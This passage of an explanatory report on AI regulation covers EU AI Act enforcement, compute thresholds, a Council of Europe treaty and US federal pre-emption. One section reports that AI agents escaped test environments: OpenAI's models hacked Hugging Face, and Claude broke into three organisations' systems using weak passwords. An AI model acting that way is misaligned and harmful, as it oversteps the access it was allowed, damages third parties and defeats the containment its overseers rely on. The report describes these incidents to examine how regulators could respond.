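The Commission decides only whether the ban was justified. If it ruled in Finland's favour, other authorities would know that 78% was too low for these pupils, but not whether 85% would be enough. The Commission could indicate an acceptable level in its reasons, as the Court of Justice allowed it to do with emissions plans. Several such rulings could gradually produce a common definition.

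If neither the Commission nor any country objects by 3 July, the ban counts as justified throughout the EU. An authority with two AI specialists may not be able to test the system in three months, so it could end up enforcing a judgement it never examined. A country that has not appointed an authority has nobody to object on its behalf.

The procedure also starts only when an authority restricts a product, so it can correct a strict decision or extend it to other countries, but it cannot identify a lax one. Spain's decision to accept the system did not trigger it. If Finland had not tested pupils with dyslexia separately, the same weak definition would have applied in both countries and nobody would have referred it to the Commission.

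Two other provisions apply when the detailed rules are at fault. If the company had followed a harmonised standard and the Commission blamed the standard for the failure, the Commission would have to open a formal objection against it. Article 82 covers a high-risk system that meets every requirement of the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or rights. A national authority can order its maker to remove the risk, and the Commission then reviews the order and can propose other measures.

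For banned practices, the deadlines are shorter, at 30 days for objections and 60 for the decision. Authorities may need this faster procedure before the standard one because, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, two additional bans apply from 2 December 2026, a year before the first high-risk duties.

Some disputes will take a different route. A disagreement over a melanoma detector would follow the equivalent procedure in medical-device law, if there is one. Cases about systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model mostly go to the AI Office.

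### Taking a government to court

If the implementer is a government, the Commission can use the infringement procedure. It sends a letter of formal notice, then a reasoned opinion, and can then bring the case before the Court of Justice. A country that ignores the judgment risks a financial penalty, but imposing one normally takes a second case because the AI Act is a regulation.

The procedure suits clear failures, such as six countries' failure to designate any AI authority by November 2026. It works much less well against a loose reading of "appropriate", because the Court of Justice accepts an administrative practice as a breach only if the practice is to some degree consistent and general. The Commission would therefore need a series of lenient decisions, and it has no routine way of learning about them.

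### Direct powers over model developers

The Commission has been able to use its full powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents and, if these are insufficient, test a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can then ask the developer to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also accept a developer's commitments and make them binding.

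The ceiling for fines is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, the same as for breaching the high-risk duties. A developer risks a fine for withholding information or refusing access as well as for breaking the substantive rules. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

These powers do not clearly allow the AI Office to rewrite a company's thresholds. Suppose a developer's framework treats a model as too dangerous only if it helps with both making and spreading a toxin, and the AI Office thinks help with making it is enough. The Commission could test the model and, if it found a serious and substantiated risk, require a filter. To order the company to adopt a different threshold, the Commission would have to argue that the framework breaches Article 55, and it would face the question on which it lost the Polish case.

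The Act allowed the Commission to replace the companies' definitions with common rules for model developers if the code of practice was late or inadequate. The Commission found the code adequate, so developers continued to define their own risk tiers.

### The planned investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

The Commission may soon use these powers against two developers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or possibly in January. Officially, the Commission had only asked for information and was assessing the replies.

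OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments during the summer. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's Claude broke into the systems of three organisations after a testing partner, Irregular, mistakenly left it with real internet access. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* adds that Claude used fairly simple techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

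The AI Office sent each developer two requests and had the answers by 24 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, which ones affected European companies, and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments. The last question bears on the developers' own definitions, because a framework that did not account for an escape during testing may have its warning levels in the wrong place.

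The companies' strongest defence is probably that the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts therefore consider models still in testing to be outside the Act. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as with Hugging Face.

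That reply makes practical sense, but the exclusion as written depends on whether the model is on the market, not on where it causes damage. Although the Act still covers tests in real-world conditions, it defines them as tests of a system for its intended purpose, and neither company intended to attack real organisations.

The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, because the duty to assess and reduce risks covers a model's development as well as its sale. The exclusion would be hard to invoke if the agents ran on a model already on sale, but if they ran on an unreleased one, the Commission would have to argue that the duty begins before release. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

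Developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the power to fine them began only on 2 August 2026, after the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could therefore argue that a fine for that attack would be retroactive. The new power would clearly cover a misleading answer to the autumn's requests.

If the courts accept the research defence, the AI Office will have little say over thresholds while a model is inside the company. That period can be long, as with the models Anthropic withheld from general release in 2026, and developers may use their most capable models internally before selling them.

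## Should AI safety definitions be the same everywhere?

Governments already disagree about which AI models need the closest oversight. The EU, California, New York and South Korea all set thresholds for training computation, the number of calculations used to train a model, but the thresholds differ. Developers face the strictest safety duties if their model exceeds the threshold and any other conditions are met.

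| Place | Training computation | Other conditions | Who can change the figure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 10^25 operations | None; the Commission can also designate a smaller model | The Commission, by delegated act | In force since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| California | Over 10^26 | Developer's revenue above $500 million a year | The legislature, with yearly advice from the state's technology department | In force since January 2026 |
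| New York | Over 10^26 | Same as California | The legislature | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea | 10^26 in the government's 2025 draft decree | Further technical criteria | The government, by decree | In force since January 2026, with no fines for at least a year |

The American threshold is ten times the European one. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, uses estimates from the research group Epoch AI to show the effect. In May 2026, Epoch listed three models above 10^26 operations (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The EU's strictest tier therefore covered about eighteen of the listed models, and the state thresholds covered three. Both counts are probably too low because developers seldom publish their compute figures. For example, Anthropic has a compliance framework for frontier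 models, but none of its models is among the three.

Suppose a developer with $300 million in yearly revenue trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations. If it sells the model in the EU, it must assess and reduce large-scale risks, but the model is below the threshold in California and New York. The developer then spends another 7 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning. This later training also counts, so the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold in both states. The developer still doesn't have to publish a safety framework there because its revenue is too low.

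Two governments can also use the same number but cover different models. The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported in January 2026 that the South Korean government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met its criteria, though all three models on Epoch's list had come out by then. Either Korea's additional criteria excluded them, or its officials used different estimates.

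The procedures for changing the figure also differ. The Commission can designate a single small model that turns out to be dangerous, whereas California's legislators would have to pass a new law to cover one. An early version of California's SB 53 told the attorney general to report on dangerous smaller developers but let only the legislature bring them under the law. CSIS describes the legislative route as much longer but more democratic.

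### South Korea's framework law

South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the act took effect on 22 January 2026. Cho (2026), in *Could you be fined for AI content?*, gives its formal title as a "Framework Act". The title fits, because parliament set the duties and left much of the detail, including the computation figure, to a government decree.

The act covers the most powerful models, AI-generated content and "high-impact" AI. Mok (2026), in *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*, lists nuclear safety, drinking water, transport, healthcare and credit decisions among the high-impact areas. While this list looks as broad as the EU's high-risk category, the government applies it only to fully automated systems and initially thought that no service in the country qualified. A melanoma app that advises a doctor would therefore probably not count as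 high-impact in South Korea, although the EU treats it as high-risk.

A Korean company that is unsure how its AI system is classified can ask the science ministry, which has 30 days to answer and can take another 30. In the EU, providers classify their own systems and an authority may check later. The Korean procedure gives one answer for the whole country, but companies may have to wait for it. Mok criticises that delay and the law's vague wording, citing a survey in which 98% of 101 AI startups had no system for complying. A startup association ran the survey, and many of those firms may have few duties under the act.

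South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government intends to impose it only on companies that ignore an order to correct a fault. The EU's maximum for high-risk breaches is roughly a thousand times as high. A company may take a duty more seriously in the country with the larger fine, even if both countries define it identically.

Sina's *韩国AI监管法规正式实施，AI产业迎来大考* (2026) reports that the decree and its supporting rules took effect on 21 July 2026. The Korea Herald reports that officials may extend the grace period beyond January 2027, depending partly on how international standards develop. So South Korea may wait for other governments to define their rules before it enforces its own.

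### A treaty that lets countries choose

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, adopted a framework convention on AI in May 2024. Its members negotiated the text for two years with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. Countries that join must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public bodies, or companies acting for them, use AI.

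For other private companies, each country can either apply the convention's principles directly or take other measures that serve the same purpose, and it must declare which it has done. If a welfare office and a bank both use AI to screen applicants, the principles would cover the welfare office in every participating country. The bank might have to follow them in one country but only existing consumer law in another.

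This flexibility helps governments with very different legal systems to sign. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its justice minister praised the freedom to adapt measures to national institutions, according to the Macedonian news site Meta.mk. But because of that freedom, it is hard to tell from a country's signature what a company must do.

A country that signs the convention is not bound by it until it ratifies, and the convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, to take effect. The signatories include the EU, the United States, Israel, Japan and Canada, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast. In March 2026 the European Parliament approved the EU's accession by 455 votes to 101, which left the final decision to the EU's governments. North Macedonia still had to analyse its own laws before ratifying.

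### The case for one rulebook

Supporters of uniform rules point first to the cost of complying with many different ones. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, says that differing definitions of AI products create uncertainty, that small businesses bear the heaviest costs, and that some services may leave states where compliance becomes too difficult. In the sharpest example, some states require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. A company can comply with both a lax law and a strict one by following the strict one, but not if the two contradict each other.

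CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which rests on CCIA's own assumptions. If state laws barely slow adoption, most of the saving disappears.

CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, but these cover a wide range of subjects. Few laws address the most powerful models, and those that do place their main duties on companies with large revenues. The argument about small businesses is therefore much stronger for rules on how people use AI than for rules on frontier safety.

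Uniform rules also stop companies from shopping for the laxest regulator. That risk is greatest where one approval gives access to every market, as with the EU's notified bodies. Some of them were willing to approve a dangerous, fictitious hip implant. The American frontier laws don't require anyone to approve a model before sale, so developers have no lenient approver to look for.

A third benefit of shared definitions is that they make evidence comparable. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. California generally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice has four deadlines, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 for harm such as damage to property. One compliance team could meet them all by using the shortest deadline each time, but a researcher would find it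 harder to tell whether incidents were becoming more common, because the same event might count in one place and not in another.

### The case for variation

Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, calls the states "laboratories of democracy" that can try out rules for Congress to copy. CSIS describes several such experiments, including an early draft of New York's RAISE Act that covered cheap models made by distillation, in which developers train a small model on a large model's output. Legislators probably added this provision after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and apparently inexpensive model. They later replaced it with California's criteria. CSIS points out that a rule naming one technique would miss small, powerful models built in other ways.

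So far, however, legislators have mostly dropped these experiments during negotiations, before they could produce results. California and New York both removed mandatory outside evaluation of models from their bills, so neither state learned whether it would have worked. Illinois kept the requirement in SB 315, which its legislators approved in 2026, and may become the first state to find out.

Some definitions also depend on values that differ between places, such as views on how freely police may scan a crowd or how a recruitment tool should weigh fairness against accuracy. This reason for letting definitions vary is weaker for catastrophic risks, since no state wants its residents to die in an engineered epidemic. Fiefia would similarly leave catastrophic risks that cross state borders to the federal government, and keep children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud with the states.

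Mistakes in a uniform definition also apply everywhere. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill in 2024, he warned that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. If California's threshold is badly wrong, New York can choose another, but a mistake in a single national threshold would affect all fifty states until Congress or a regulator corrected it.

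Finally, a place may want more protection than the agreed minimum. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, does not oppose a national standard but thinks Congress should find the strongest protections in state law and match them.

### Washington and the states

The United States is now testing these arguments. Under its constitution, Congress can pre-empt (override) state laws. President Trump has demanded a single federal standard since November 2025, and several proposals have followed. They differ in whether they would replace the state rules with anything.

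| Proposal | What states would lose | Federal duties in their place |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Power to regulate AI, for ten years | None |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Some broadband funding, if their AI laws are "onerous"; federal lawsuits | None |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Rules on AI development | None until Congress acts |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Rules on AI development, for three years | Safety frameworks and audits, which also expire after three years |
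| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Frameworks, audits, licensed verifiers and emergency orders |
| Proposed revision, November 2026 | Only rules weaker than the federal ones | As above, with wider incident reporting and rules on AI that helps build AI |

The Senate removed the moratorium from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Members of both parties have opposed overriding the states. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was instrumental in blocking the first attempt, according to the Associated Press's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

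The executive branch then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. The Justice Department set up a task force to challenge them, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed to treat some of them as pre-empted where they conflict with federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's reply that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this. According to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026), the White House's framework would let states control their own AI purchases and keep general laws on fraud and child protection. It would stop them from regulating how companies develop models.

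The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the main attempt to replace state rules with federal ones. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets of the bill's pre-emption clause. States would keep their general laws, rules on how people use AI, and protections for children.

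The bill is stricter in some respects than the state laws it would override. It requires a yearly independent audit, which California and New York do not. It also covers some developers that the two states exempt. The state laws set their thresholds by revenue alone, whereas the bill applies to developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A company that spends $2 billion on training but has just over $50 million in revenue would have to publish a framework under the bill but not under SB 53.

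Still, a federal law would not produce a uniform definition of safety. Under the bill, the largest developers would be expected to reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", defined as enough mitigation for a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is about as hard to test as "appropriate accuracy". Private verifiers would each propose their own benchmarks and methods for applying the standard, and a new Commerce Department official would license the verifiers whose plans are adequate. Two developers with different verifiers could face different tests under the same law.

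The bill contains some protection against lax verifiers. They must show that they are independent of the AI industry, and they can lose their licence if a model they verified turns out not to meet the standard. But the developer still chooses and hires its verifier, as device makers choose a notified body.

The midterm elections of November 2026 gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor pre-emption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. By the end of the month Trahan had not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors will have to introduce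 it again. President Trump could veto a version that leaves stricter state laws standing. Democrats are expected to hold 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

### Do places compete upwards or downwards?

People who want uniform rules often fear that states or countries will weaken their laws to attract companies. Supporters of variation expect good rules to spread. Both have happened with frontier AI.

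California lowered the casualty threshold for a catastrophic incident from 100 in earlier bills to 50, and added loss of control over a model to its list of risks. New York and Illinois followed on both, and Illinois then went further with its audits. California legislated first even though it is home to many of the developers and so had the most to lose from strict rules.

Other states have retreated. Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with one based on notice before any court had ruled on lawsuits by Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia's bill in Utah passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate after the White House called it "unfixable". New York also weakened its RAISE Act before finalizing it.

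None of these retreats shows a state competing to attract companies. Federal pressure and industry lobbying explain them at least as well, and both would persist under a single national law because companies would lobby Congress instead. The upward examples are not clear evidence of competition either, because CSIS attributes much of the convergence to the same experts, campaigners and companies taking part in each debate.

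Older cases suggest that whether standards rise or fall depends on who benefits and who is harmed. A generous emissions plan like Poland's favoured a country's own factories at its neighbours' expense, whereas American school standards mostly rose until Oklahoma and a few other states lowered theirs. Frontier AI resembles the emissions case more closely, because a state that weakened its rules would keep the jobs but share the danger with everyone else.

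### Is the science ready for a number?

The figure of 10^26 operations comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but most state bills still use its number. CSIS reports that the EU's negotiators also used that number as a benchmark, but settled on one ten times lower. The gap between the US and EU figures therefore reflects political choices more than a measurement of danger.

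A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, matching a model trained today with 10^26 operations would take about 1.1 × 10^25 operations in two years, well under the American threshold and just above the European one. After three years, the figure would be below both.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the responsible official can only raise the compute threshold, even though the official must take efficiency gains into account, which would usually call for lowering it. CSIS notes that a higher threshold could be right, for example if models at 10^26 operations ran for months without serious incidents. But if small models became dangerous, Congress would have to act.

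This is a good argument against using computation to measure danger, but a weaker one against using it to decide who must report to a regulator. A developer knows how much computation a model used before testing it, and a threshold set too low only brings in some harmless models. Governments have agreed more easily on numbers that don't depend on scientific evidence. The American frontier laws share a threshold of $1 billion in damage, because how much harm counts as a catastrophe is a matter of judgement.

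### Would a common minimum be enough?

CSIS compared nine sets of frontier rules, including six state bills, the EU's code and voluntary commitments by companies. Under all nine, developers would write a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess risks and take measures to reduce them. CSIS also cites Oxford researchers who found that companies' own frameworks largely match the EU's code. A common minimum could therefore achieve much of the saving in compliance costs, because one framework and one set of tests would serve most places. A developer that hires an auditor for Illinois could send the same report to regulators elsewhere.

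The saving would be smaller for rules on the use of AI, where definitions vary more and some laws conflict. The minimum might also be too low. CSIS calls the shared measures the lowest common denominator that everyone involved could accept. It cites a 2025 Future of Life Institute index in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism.

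Shared duties would not make the definitions comparable either. Under all nine sets of rules, a developer can decide what counts as significant help with a biological weapon. The FRONTIER Act gives a federal official 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks, and that official could require every developer to run the same tests and report the scores. States could then set different pass marks on a common scale, as countries do for rivers, without each designing its own tests.

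Trahan's revision would also need a way to decide which state laws are "more protective". Suppose the federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident and required yearly audits, while New York kept its 72-hour deadline and required no audits. New York's incident rule would be stricter, but its law as a whole might be weaker. If a court compared the laws rule by rule, the 72-hour deadline would survive, but if it compared them as a whole, New York could lose it. Industry could reasonably complain that a vague test would replace the patchwork of state laws with years of litigation, so the sponsors would have to specify who compares the laws and by what measure.
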